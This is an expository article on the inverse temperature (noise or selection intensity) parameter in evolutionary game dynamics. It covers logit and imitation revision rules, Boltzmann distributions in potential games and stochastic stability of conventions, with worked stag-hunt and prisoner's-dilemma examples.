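# Noise and selection intensity in games where players update their strategies: the inverse temperature parameter

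## The parameter, the two revision rules and the two limits

Game theory is the study of decisions in which what one person gets depends on what others do. Classical game theorists ask how perfectly rational players would behave. Many later models in economics, biology and statistical physics assume much less. Players start with some strategy, get a chance to change it from time to time, and change it partly at random. In many of these models, a single number, β, sets how strongly payoffs influence the change. At β = 0, players ignore payoffs. As β grows, they choose the better-paying option more often, and in the limit of infinite β they always choose it.

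The formula containing β comes from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, where β is one over the temperature and is therefore called the inverse temperature. Physicists who study games mostly write its reciprocal, the noise level K = 1/β. Biologists call β the selection intensity. Economists often write it as λ and tend to interpret it as precision or rationality. These interpretations differ, but the arithmetic of a single decision is the same under each.

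### Games, best responses and revision

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. With two players and a few strategies, all of this fits in a table, the payoff matrix. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use these numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, where each entry is what the player choosing the row receives:

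| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the usual story, the players are two suspects in separate cells, defecting means confessing, and the payoffs are reductions in sentence. A player's best response is the option with the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defection is always the best response here because it yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, even though mutual cooperation would give both players a higher payoff of 3 each.

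The stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, has more than one equilibrium. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or either can settle for a hare. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field for physicists, give it these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 4 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 2/3, which gives the two options the same average payoff. The stag equilibrium has a higher payoff than the hare equilibrium, but the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning that its strategy is the better reply to an opponent who plays each option half the time. Against such an opponent, hare earns 3.5 on average and stag earns 2.5.

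The definition of equilibrium does not specify which of these outcomes players will reach, or how. To specify that, a model needs a revision rule, which gives the probability of each possible switch when a player gets the chance to make one. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) describes a set-up in which these chances arrive at random times. A player looks at how the others are currently playing, chooses based on immediate payoff alone, and must keep that choice until the next chance.

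### Payoff in place of energy

A physical system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature moves at random among its possible states. In the long run, the probability of finding it in a given state follows the Boltzmann distribution, which is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), with temperature measured in units of energy. All states are about equally likely when the temperature is much larger than the energy differences between them. At low temperatures, each extra unit of energy reduces a state's probability so much that the system is almost always in one of its lowest-energy states. For two states one unit apart, the lower is 1.1 times as likely as the higher at temperature 10, and about 22,000 times as likely at temperature 0.1.

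The Boltzmann formula becomes a theory of choice when payoff replaces minus energy and β replaces one over temperature. For one player choosing among a few options, this is just relabelling. A population is more complicated because, as Szabó and Fáth point out, a physical theory normally has a single function to minimise or maximise, while a game has about as many payoff functions as players, and each player's move changes the payoffs the others face. So a Boltzmann formula for each decision doesn't guarantee a Boltzmann distribution for the population.

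### Two comparisons, one curve

Under the logit rule, a player looks over their own options, works out what each would pay if everybody else stayed put, and picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(β uᵢ) / [exp(β u₁) + exp(β u₂) + … + exp(β uₙ)]

where uᵢ is the payoff of option i. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Under the Fermi imitation rule, the player instead picks another player at random, compares that player's payoff with their own, and copies the other's strategy with probability

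P(copy) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (other's payoff − own payoff))]

The rule is named after the Fermi function of statistical mechanics, which has the same form. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) relates the rule's selection intensity to an inverse temperature.

With only two options the logit rule collapses to the same curve. Divide the top and bottom of its formula by exp(β u₁), and the probability of option 1 becomes 1/[1 + exp(−β(u₁ − u₂))]. Either way, the result depends only on β multiplied by a payoff difference. For a difference of 1 the numbers are:

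| β | K | Odds on the better option | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.105 to 1 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 |

Near β = 0 the curve is almost a straight line, and the probability is close to 1/2 + βΔ/4, where Δ is the payoff difference. For Δ = 1, this gives 0.525 at β = 0.1, which is correct to three decimals, and 0.75 at β = 1, which is slightly too high. Biologists call the straight part weak selection. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) describes it as the range where random fluctuations mainly drive the dynamics and payoffs add only a slight bias.

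Both rules apply the same curve, but to different payoff differences, so they can push a player in opposite directions. Take two players in the stag hunt at β = 1, one hunting hare and the other stag. The hare hunter earns 3. Under the logit rule, this player compares that with the 5 that stag would earn against the present partner, a gain of 2, and switches to stag with probability 0.88. Under the imitation rule, the same player compares 3 with the partner's payoff of 0 and copies the partner with probability 0.05. Raising β widens the gap between these probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, both rules favour defection, but to different degrees. A cooperator facing a defector would gain 1 by defecting but earns 5 less than the defector, so at β = 1 the probability of switching is 0.73 under the logit rule and 0.993 under imitation.

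A logit player must also know every available option and what the others are currently doing, whereas an imitator only needs to see one other player's strategy and payoff. Szabó and Tőke used the imitation rule in their 1998 paper, *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, and note that their players ignore how their own surroundings would change the payoff of the strategy they copy. Imitation also cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays any more, so once everyone in a population plays the same strategy, nobody changes again, whatever the value of β. Under the logit rule, every option keeps some chance of being chosen as long as β is finite.

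### The two limits

In the infinite-noise limit, β = 0, every exponential in the logit formula equals 1, so each of n options has probability 1/n. The imitation formula gives a probability of 1/2 of copying the other player, whatever the payoffs. A logit player in the stag hunt therefore hunts stag half the time, even if nobody else does, whereas an imitator who hunts hare can switch only by copying a stag hunter. If one in ten of the others hunts stag, a hare hunter who gets the chance to revise switches with probability 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.05. In a population of such imitators, strategy frequencies change by chance alone, which biologists call neutral drift, until only one strategy is left.

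In the zero-noise limit, β grows without bound and the logit rule becomes a best response. This follows from dividing the top and bottom of the logit formula by the exponential of β times the largest payoff, since every term for a worse option then shrinks to zero. Options that tie for best get equal shares. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, prove that the logit choice converges to an even spread over the best responses in this limit, and to an even spread over all options as β approaches zero.

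An imitator in the zero-noise limit always copies someone who earns more and never someone who earns less. This need not be a best response. The hare hunter from before stays with hare for ever while paired with that stag hunter, although switching to stag would raise their payoff by 2. When two players earn the same, the formula gives 1/2 at every β, and therefore also in the limit. Szabó and Fáth also describe a rule called "imitate if better", which differs from zero-noise Fermi imitation only in that a player keeps the old strategy in a tie. The difference can matter in games where payoffs take only a few values.

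In the zero-noise limit, it is still random who gets to revise and, under imitation, whom they look at. But Traulsen and Hauert stress that only the order of the payoffs matters in this limit, so an arbitrarily small advantage has the same effect as a huge one. At finite β, the size of the payoff difference also matters. For example, with β = 10 and a payoff difference of 0.001, the better option gets a probability of only 0.5025. Whether a given β is large therefore depends on the payoffs it multiplies.

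### Payoff units

Adding a constant c to every payoff changes neither rule. In the logit formula, each term gains the same factor, exp(βc), which cancels, and in the imitation formula c drops out of the payoff difference. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, because β × 2u = 2β × u. So β has units of one over payoff, and K has units of payoff. A β of 1 per euro is the same as a β of 0.01 per euro cent.

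We can't tell from a β of 5 in one game and a β of 2 in another which players were noisier unless we also know the stakes. Multiplying β by a typical payoff difference gives a number without units. Szabó and Tőke set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1, so their noise parameter K can be read as a fraction of that payoff. They also add up each player's payoffs over all their games. In the simpler version of their model, each player has five games, four against neighbours and one against themselves. If Szabó and Tőke had averaged these payoffs instead, the same K would have meant five times as much noise relative to payoffs.

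Nash equilibria have no such dependence on scale, since multiplying all payoffs by a positive number leaves them unchanged. Adding a constant to a single column of the matrix, which gives a bonus to anyone whose partner makes a particular choice, does not change them either. This bonus does not affect the logit rule, because it adds the same amount to both options a player is comparing. It does affect imitation, because it can change which player earns more without changing anyone's incentives. Suppose every hunter in the stag hunt gets 10 extra whenever the partner hunts hare. In a mixed pair, the stag hunter now earns 10 and the hare hunter still earns 3, so at β = 1 the probability that the hare hunter copies the stag hunter rises from 0.05 to 0.999.

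All of this depends on the exponential form. Szabó and Fáth describe an imitation rule, from work by Martin Nowak and colleagues, that weights strategies by payoff raised to a power k. Under that rule, doubling all payoffs has no effect, but adding a constant to them does. Anyone who uses the exponential form instead assumes that players respond to payoff differences rather than ratios.

### Noise and mutation

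β controls the randomness in how players compare payoffs. Many models also include a second kind of randomness, mutation, in which a player switches to a random strategy without comparing payoffs. Economists tend to call this experimentation.

Blume compares the logit rule, which he calls log-linear, with a mistakes model, in which a player best-responds with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws an option from a fixed distribution. Under the logit rule, the probability of an error depends on how much payoff the player loses by making it. In the stag hunt, a player loses 2 by hunting hare when the partner hunts stag, and 4 by hunting stag when the partner hunts hare. In the mistakes model with ε = 0.1 and mistaken draws split evenly, each error has probability 0.05. Under the logit rule, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.018 at β = 1, and 0.018 and 0.0003 at β = 2. Both errors become rarer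 as β rises, but the probability of the error with the larger loss falls much faster. This difference affects which errors could move a population from one equilibrium to the other.

At β = 0 the logit rule is the same as mutation, because each player picks at random from all the strategies. Imitation does not become mutation at any β, because an imitator can only copy a strategy that somebody already plays. Models of imitation therefore often include a separate mutation rate. Szabó and Fáth explain that with even a small mutation rate, a population in which everyone plays the same strategy will not stay that way forever. In such a model, "more noise" is ambiguous because it can mean either a lower β or a higher mutation rate.

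### Where the formula came from

Psychologists had the choice rule before game theorists did. Blume traces this kind of random choice back to Louis Thurstone in 1927. In 1959 Duncan Luce published *Individual Choice Behavior*, which contains what Decision Science News calls the ratio rule. Under this rule, each alternative has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Setting each strength to exp(β × payoff) gives the logit rule.

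The economist Daniel McFadden, who recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce, reached the formula from a different assumption. He assumed that a person's utility for each option has a part the researcher can observe plus a random part the researcher cannot, and that the person always chooses the option with the highest total. The statistician Germán Rodríguez states that if the random parts are independent and follow the type I extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the probability of choosing option j is exp(observed part of j) divided by the sum of such terms over all options. With two options, this follows because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is exactly the S-shape above. If the random parts are multiplied by K, the exponents become payoff divided by K, so β is the inverse of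 the scale of the random parts.

On this reading, nobody makes mistakes. Szabó and Fáth give several explanations that lead to the same K: players may make mistakes, have small hidden payoffs of their own, or find information costly to gather. We can't tell which explanation is right from a fitted β alone.

In 1963, Roy Glauber gave the Ising model, a lattice of magnetic spins that point up or down, a rule for changing over time. At each step, a randomly chosen spin flips with probability 1/[1 + exp(ΔE/K)], where ΔE is the energy the flip would add. Repeated often enough, this brings the lattice to the Boltzmann distribution. The flip probability depends on the energies of the spin's two states while its neighbours stay fixed. A logit player makes the same comparison, with payoffs in place of energies. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, credit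 Hans Föllmer with the first economic models to borrow random fields from this area of physics, in 1974. Blume later brought the logit rule into games with *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), in which players live on a lattice and interact only with their neighbours.

Five years later, Szabó and Tőke used the same curve but applied it to the difference between a neighbour's payoff and the player's own. This difference does not generally correspond to a change in energy. They introduced K "to permit irrational choices", and said they also wanted a rule that would suit the approximation method they were using alongside their simulations.

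## Two players who revise in turn: an exact Boltzmann distribution

A Boltzmann formula for each decision does not guarantee a Boltzmann distribution for the players as a group. But when two players take turns revising by the logit rule in the stag hunt, the pair does follow one, although the quantity in the exponent is not how much the players earn. This version of the game uses C for hunting stag and D for hunting hare:

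| | Other hunts stag (C) | Other hunts hare (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (C) | 1 | −0.8 |
| Hunt hare (D) | 0.9 | 0 |

A player whose partner hunts stag gains 0.1 by hunting stag rather than hare, and a player whose partner hunts hare gains 0.8 by hunting hare rather than stag, so both CC and DD are equilibria. Each player's payoff is 1 higher in CC than in DD, but DD is risk-dominant, as in the earlier version of the game.

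### Four outcomes and the moves between them

At each step, a coin toss decides which of the two players revises, and that player applies the logit rule. The next outcome depends only on the present one, so the process is a Markov chain. It has four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the first player's choice. The pair can't go from CC to DD in one step because both players would have to switch.

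To move from CC to DC, the first player must get the chance to revise, which has probability 1/2, and then choose hare against a stag hunter, which has probability 1/[1 + exp(0.1β)]. To move back, the same player must again get the chance to revise, with probability 1/2, and then choose stag, with probability 1/[1 + exp(−0.1β)]. At β = 5, the move from CC to DC has probability 0.19 and the move back has probability 0.31. At the same β, the move from DD to CD has probability 0.009 and the move back has probability 0.49.

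In the long run, the share of time in each outcome settles down to a value that does not depend on the starting point. These shares must make the total flow into each outcome equal the total flow out of it. A stronger condition, detailed balance, requires the flows between each pair of outcomes to cancel separately:

π(x) P(x→y) = π(y) P(y→x)

Here π(x) is the long-run probability of outcome x, and P(x→y) is the probability of moving from x to y in one step. If we find probabilities that satisfy this equation for every pair of outcomes, the total flow into each outcome also equals the total flow out, so these probabilities are the long-run distribution.

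For CC and DC, the condition gives π(CC)/π(DC) = P(DC→CC)/P(CC→DC) = exp(0.1β). For DD and CD, it gives π(DD)/π(CD) = exp(0.8β). The other two pairs give the same ratios with the players' roles swapped, so CD and DC are equally likely. If each of these has weight 1, CC has weight exp(0.1β) and DD has weight exp(0.8β). Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = exp(0.1β) + 2 + exp(0.8β), gives the probabilities. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, state the same formula for any symmetric game with two players and two strategies.

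| β | CC | CD | DC | DD | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.226 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.937 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.998 | 0.0009 |

As β rises, the players respond to their payoffs more accurately but earn less. At β = 10 they earn almost nothing, although they could earn 1 each.

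### Potential and total payoff

The total payoff is 2 at CC and 0 at DD, but the transition probabilities don't depend on these totals, because a revising player compares only their own payoffs from the two strategies and ignores the effect on their partner. At β = 5, DD is easier to enter than CC and harder to leave. A revising player switches from stag to hare with probability 0.38 in CC, and from hare to stag with probability 0.018 in DD. From a mismatch, the next revision leads to DD with probability 0.49 and to CC with probability 0.31.

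When a player switches strategy, the potential V changes by exactly that player's change in payoff. If we set V to 0 at CD and DC, it is 0.1 at CC and 0.8 at DD, and the weight of each outcome is exp(βV).

A bonus that depends only on the partner's choice does not affect the logit rule, so it leaves the potential unchanged. If each player got 10 extra whenever the partner hunted stag, each would get 11 in CC and 0 in DD, but at β = 5 the pair would still spend 94% of the time in DD.

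### Any game with a potential

The derivation works for any finite number of players and strategies, as long as the game has a potential. Take two outcomes, x and y, that differ only in player i's choice, and suppose that each of the n players is equally likely to revise. Then

P(x→y) = (1/n) exp[β uᵢ(y)] / (sum over player i's options)

The formula for P(y→x) has uᵢ(x) in place of uᵢ(y) and the same denominator, because the denominator depends only on what the others are doing. So

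P(x→y)/P(y→x) = exp(β[uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)]) = exp(β[V(y) − V(x)])

The last step is the definition of a potential. Detailed balance therefore holds with

π(x) = exp[βV(x)]/Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βV) over all outcomes. No other long-run distribution is possible at finite β, because the players can get from any outcome to any other by switching one after another, as Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, point out.

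Ferraioli and Ventre (2012), in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, credit the theorem to Blume's 1993 paper, while *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* credits this proof to the economist Peyton Young. Blume also shows the converse, that the logit rule satisfies detailed balance only if the game has a potential. He notes that every symmetric two-player, two-strategy game has one. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, for example, the potential is 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when only one player cooperates and 3 at mutual defection.

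Engineers who use the logit rule to coordinate machines call it log-linear learning. Under another rule, the Metropolis rule from physics simulations, a player considers one option at random and switches to it if its payoff is at least as high as the current one's. If its payoff is lower, the player switches with probability exp(−β × loss). *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) shows that both rules lead to the same long-run distribution in a potential game, although the behaviour on the way there differs. So even with perfect data on how often each outcome occurs in the long run, we could not tell which rule the players use.

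### Players as spins

In the lattice model of *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction*, each player plays the same game with several neighbours. If the two-player game has a potential, the lattice game has one too, which is the sum of the two-player potentials over all pairs of neighbours. When one player switches strategy, only the terms for that player's own pairs change, and their sum changes by the player's payoff gain. The long-run distribution is again exp(βV)/Z, where V is the potential of the whole lattice, and this is true for any network of neighbours. Konno and Ioannides credit Blume with recognising that physicists' Gibbs distributions can be read as the result of logit choices.

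If minus the potential is the energy, the logit rule in a two-strategy game is exactly Glauber's rule for flipping spins. Ferraioli and Ventre call them "two ways of looking at the same Markov chain". The lecture *Thermodynamical behaviour in evolutionary games* gives the translation into the Ising model. Write σ = +1 for a stag hunter and σ = −1 for a hare hunter. The potential of one pair is then

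V = Jσ₁σ₂ + h(σ₁ + σ₂) + constant

with J = 0.225 and h = −0.175 for the stag hunt above. The coupling J rewards agreement, as in a ferromagnet. The field h pushes both players towards hare. In games where players do best by choosing differently, J is negative, and on a square lattice the strategies tend to form a chequerboard.

This translation lets us apply known results from physics. Suppose players on a square lattice get 1 for each neighbour they match and 0 for each they don't, so the field is zero. Lars Onsager's 1944 exact solution of the Ising model then gives a critical noise level of K = 1/ln(1 + √2), about 1.13, or β of about 0.88. On a very large lattice, one of the two strategies holds a lasting majority below this noise level, and the two are equally common above it. The stag hunt has no such threshold, since its field favours hare at every positive β.

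Much of the theory concerns the zero-noise limit, where the distribution concentrates on the outcome with the highest potential. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) instead applies the formula to networks of agents at finite β, where other outcomes still have positive probability.

### Entropy and free energy

The entropy S = −Σ p ln p, summed over the outcomes, measures how evenly probability is spread among them. In the stag hunt, S is 1.39 at β = 0, the maximum for four outcomes, and falls to 1.32 at β = 1, 0.30 at β = 5 and 0.01 at β = 10.

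The lecture on thermodynamical behaviour also derives the Boltzmann distribution as the one that maximises

average potential + K × S

Physicists usually flip the sign of this quantity, call the result free energy and minimise it. K sets the weight of entropy relative to average potential. Entropy appears because some kinds of outcome can come about in more ways than others, not because any player cares about it.

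In the stag hunt, there are two ways for exactly one player to hunt stag and only one way for both to do so. The two mismatches have a total weight of 2 and CC has weight exp(0.1β), so a mismatch is more likely than CC until β reaches about 6.9, even though CC has the higher potential. In a group of 100 players, there are about 10²⁹ ways for exactly half to hunt stag and still only one way for everyone to do so.

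The average potential rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the potential, just as a body's heat capacity in physics is tied to fluctuations in its energy. Since a variance is never negative, a higher β never lowers the average potential. In the stag hunt, the average potential rises from 0.225 at β = 0 to 0.753 at β = 5, while the average payoff falls from 0.275 to 0.030.

Campbell (2005), in *A Gibbsian Approach to Potential Game Theory*, obtains the same distribution without a revision rule, by imagining many copies of one game and assuming that their average potential stays constant. β is then the value that produces the observed average. Conservation of energy justifies this assumption in physics, but no such law applies to a potential. The assumption also means that when one copy's potential rises, another's must fall, which Campbell acknowledges runs counter to purely rational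 behaviour. The argument from detailed balance needs no conservation law, so it is a better reason to call K a temperature. It does need a potential, players who revise one at a time, and a β that they all share.

### Games with no potential

A potential exists only if the payoff gains around every closed loop of switches add up to zero. Blume explains that checking four-step loops, in which two players each switch and then switch back, is enough. In the stag hunt, the loop CC, DC, DD, CD, CC gives −0.1 + 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.

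*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small game that fails this test. Two cars meet at an intersection without signals, and each announces a low or high priority. The car with the higher priority goes first, and car A goes first if they tie. Having to wait lowers a car's payoff by 1.

| Switch | Result | Gain to the car that switches |
|---|---|---|
| B goes from low to high | B now goes first | +1 |
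| A goes from low to high | A wins the tie | +1 |
| B goes from high to low | A still goes first | 0 |
| A goes from high to low | A wins the tie | 0 |

After these four switches the cars are back where they started, but the gains add up to 2. No single function of the state can match these gains, because it must return to its starting value. Under the logit rule, the product of the transition probabilities around this loop is exp(2β) times the product in the opposite direction, or 7.4 times at β = 1. The cars still have a long-run distribution, but detailed balance fails. At β = 1, they complete about one net circuit for every 36 revisions.

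This has an observable effect. Blume and Durlauf explain in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models* that under detailed balance, a recording of long-run play has the same statistics forwards and backwards. For the two cars, the statistics change when the recording is played backwards.

Lin and colleagues split the gains in any such game into a part that has a potential and a part that only circulates. For the two cars, the circulating part is 0.5 per switch. Subtracting it leaves gains of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero. They prove that when β is small, the long-run distribution is close to the Boltzmann distribution of the remaining potential, with errors only of second order in β. Even at β = 1 the match is fairly good:

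| Priorities | True probability | Boltzmann approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.153 | 0.143 |
| Only B high | 0.212 | 0.235 |
| Both high | 0.372 | 0.387 |
| Only A high | 0.263 | 0.235 |

So the frequencies of the outcomes can look like thermal equilibrium while the cars keep circulating.

Averaging payoffs over neighbours instead of summing them can also remove the potential. Blume and Durlauf consider three people on a line who like to match their neighbours. Suppose each chooses +1 or −1 and earns their own choice times the average choice of their neighbours. Everyone starts at −1, and then the first and middle persons switch. If the first person switches first, the changes in payoff that the two get from their own switches add up to −2. If the middle person switches first, they add up to 0. With a potential, the total would be the same in either order. If payoffs are sums over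 neighbours, both orders give −2, and the potential exists.

The Boltzmann theorem does not cover imitation, even when the game has a potential.

### Simultaneous revision and unequal β

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, study players who all revise at the same moment. In one of their examples, a two-player coordination game where neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, simultaneous revision gives all four outcomes a long-run probability of 0.25 at every finite β. At high β, two mismatched players keep swapping strategies because each responds to the other's previous strategy.

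In the stag hunt, their general formula makes the two players' choices statistically independent in the long run. At β = 5, this gives DD a probability of 0.911 instead of 0.937, and each mismatch 0.043 instead of 0.017. The chance that a given player hunts hare is 0.955 under both schemes, so a model that assumes the wrong scheme can still predict the right average number of stag hunters while getting the number of matched pairs wrong. Auletta and colleagues prove that averages of this kind also agree in larger groups if the payoffs come from two-player potential games between neighbours and the network splits into two sets with links only between them. A square lattice with open edges splits this way, like the colours of a chessboard.

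Unequal values of β cause a different problem. If the players have β₁ and β₂, each payoff gain around the stag hunt's loop is multiplied by the β of the player who switches. The total is then 0.9(β₂ − β₁), which is zero only if β₁ = β₂. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 5, one direction around the loop is about 37 times as likely as the other. In the more likely direction, the noisier player changes strategy first and the more precise player follows. Nothing in the logit rule brings the players' βs together, whereas two physical bodies in contact would exchange heat until their temperatures were equal.

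For an exact Boltzmann distribution, the game must have a potential after we multiply each player's payoffs by that player's β. Blume and Durlauf state the condition for their model as βᵢJᵢⱼ = βⱼJⱼᵢ, where Jᵢⱼ is how much player i cares about matching player j, so a player with twice the other's β must care half as much. Players can also have different βs in additive games, where a player's gain from switching does not depend on what anyone else does. According to *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026), the long-run distribution in these games is a product of separate distributions, one for each player. The prisoner's dilemma is additive when cooperating means paying a fixed cost to give the other player a fixed benefit, but the stag hunt is not additive.

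### Games close to a potential game

Real payoffs are unlikely to fit a potential exactly, so it matters how much of the result survives a small error. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, measure the distance δ between a game and a potential game as the largest difference between their payoff gains for the same switch. If the game has m outcomes, they prove that no outcome's long-run probability differs from its Boltzmann value by more than

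tanh[β δ (m − 1)]

With four outcomes and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error is 0.03 at β = 1 and 0.29 at β = 10, so it weakens as noise falls. It can also be very loose. For the two cars at β = 1, where δ is 0.5, the bound is 0.91, while the largest actual error in the table above is 0.028.

Candogan and colleagues also show that, in the zero-noise limit, every outcome that keeps a positive probability has a potential within 4δ(m − 1) of the maximum. In the stag hunt, DD's potential is 0.7 higher than that of the next-best outcome. If we change the payoffs so that no gain from switching shifts by more than 0.05, the allowed gap is 0.6, so DD is still the only outcome left. When two outcomes have nearly the same potential, a small change in payoffs can change which of them remains. In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) study games with only a weaker kind of potential,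 one that tracks best responses but not the exact size of payoff gains. They show that the logit rule still leads to Nash equilibria in these games but need not select the one with the highest potential.

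## Coordination in a large group as noise vanishes: which convention lasts

When two players take turns revising their strategies by the logit rule, they spend almost all their time at the risk-dominant outcome if β is high. Larger groups tend to settle on the same outcome, and other kinds of noise often lead to it too. But these results describe the very long run, and a large group may take impractically long to reach that outcome.

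In economics, a convention is a state in which everyone plays the same equilibrium strategy, such as driving on the left. Nobody wants to be the only one to change, even if everyone would prefer that they all drove on the right.

### Eleven hunters

Take 11 hunters who play the first version of the stag hunt, where stag earns 5 against stag and 0 against hare, and hare earns 3 against stag and 4 against hare. Each hunter uses one strategy against all ten others and receives the average payoff. One randomly chosen hunter revises at a time. If k of the ten others hunt stag, the gain from hunting stag rather than hare is

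0.6k − 4

This is negative when k is 6 or less and positive when k is 7 or more.

Suppose there is no noise, so everyone who revises plays a best response. If at most six of the 11 hunt stag, the group ends up hunting hare for ever. If at least eight do, it ends up hunting stag for ever. With exactly seven, the outcome depends on who revises next, because any hare hunter would switch to stag and any stag hunter would switch to hare. Blume proves in *Population Games* that a noise-free population stays in a state for ever exactly when that state is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's current action is their only best response. Both conventions are strict Nash equilibria, so the group stays in whichever one it reaches.

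With any noise at all, the group leaves each convention again and again, and its long-run distribution no longer depends on where it starts. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the noise vanishes. Letting β grow without bound therefore usually selects one convention, whereas if β is infinite from the outset, the convention that lasts depends on the group's history.

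*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) introduced this idea of stability. Until then, biologists had mostly asked whether a population could withstand one small invasion by players of another strategy, and both conventions in the stag hunt can. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) instead studied mutations that can occur in every period, so that several can accumulate before the population recovers. That paper and a separate one by Young (1993) showed that the risk-dominant convention is the stochastically stable one in coordination games with two strategies.

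### Adding up the cost of mistakes

At high β, the logit probability of choosing an option whose payoff is d below the best one is roughly exp(−βd). Call d the loss of that step, which is zero for a best response. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the losses add up, and a path with total loss C has a probability of roughly exp(−βC). As β grows, the path between two conventions with the smallest total loss becomes so much more likely than those with larger losses that we can ignore the rest.

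The 11 hunters must make seven mistakes to leave the hare convention. The first hunter to try stag loses 4, the next loses 3.4, and the rest lose 2.8, 2.2, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4, for a total of 15.4. Once seven hunters choose stag, the group can reach the stag convention by best responses alone. The group needs only four mistakes to leave the stag convention, with losses of 2, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 4.4. The hare convention is stochastically stable because leaving it requires a larger total loss.

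The Boltzmann theorem also gives the exact odds for this game. The group spends exp(11β) times as long with everyone hunting hare as with everyone hunting stag, where 11 is 15.4 minus 4.4. At β = 1, the ratio is about 60,000 to 1.

Games with more than two conventions need a more general comparison, and *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2018) gives one for the logit rule. For each state, we draw arrows so that exactly one route leads to it from every other state. We then add up the arrows' resistances, which measure how unlikely each move becomes as noise vanishes. The stochastically stable states are those with the smallest possible total. With two conventions, this again means comparing 4.4 with 15.4. With three, comparing them in pairs can give the wrong answer, because the easiest route between two conventions may go through the third.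 *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players* (Miękisz, 2012) mentions an example of Young's in which a strategy is risk-dominant against each of the others but is not stochastically stable.

### Uniform, logit and probit mistakes

Kandori and colleagues assumed that every mistake is equally likely, however much payoff the player loses by it. William Sandholm's lecture *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* treats this rule, logit and probit in a common form. It writes the probability of a mistake as roughly exp(−βc) and compares how c depends on the payoff lost under each rule.

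Uniform mistakes have a probability of exp(−β), so each one costs 1. Under the probit rule, every option's payoff receives an independent, normally distributed disturbance with variance 1/β, and the player picks the highest total. The difference between two such disturbances has variance 2/β, and the chance that it exceeds d falls roughly as exp(−βd²/4). The cost therefore grows with the square of the loss. For the 11 hunters, the three rules give these totals:

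| Noise | Cost of a mistake that loses d | Cost of leaving hare | Cost of leaving stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Logit | d | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Probit | d²/4 | 11.0 | 1.7 |

We can compare costs within a row but not between rows, because the units of β differ by row. β has no units under uniform mistakes, units of 1/payoff under logit, and units of 1/payoff² under probit.

All three rules select hare. Sandholm shows that the rules must agree whenever payoffs change linearly with the share of the population playing each strategy, as they do when everyone plays the same two-player game against everyone else. The hare convention then takes more mistakes to leave, and those mistakes also reduce a player's payoff by more.

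Uniform mistakes and logit can select different conventions when payoffs are not linear. In an example of Sandholm's, hare always yields 2 and stag yields sx², where x is the share of the population hunting stag. When s = 7, stag becomes the better choice once about 53% of the population hunts it. Leaving hare therefore takes slightly more mistakes than leaving stag, so uniform mistakes select hare. But the first player to abandon stag loses 5, while the first to abandon hare loses only 2. In a large group, the payoff losses from the mistakes needed to leave a convention add up to 0.71 per member of the group for hare and 1.05 for stag, so logit selects stag.

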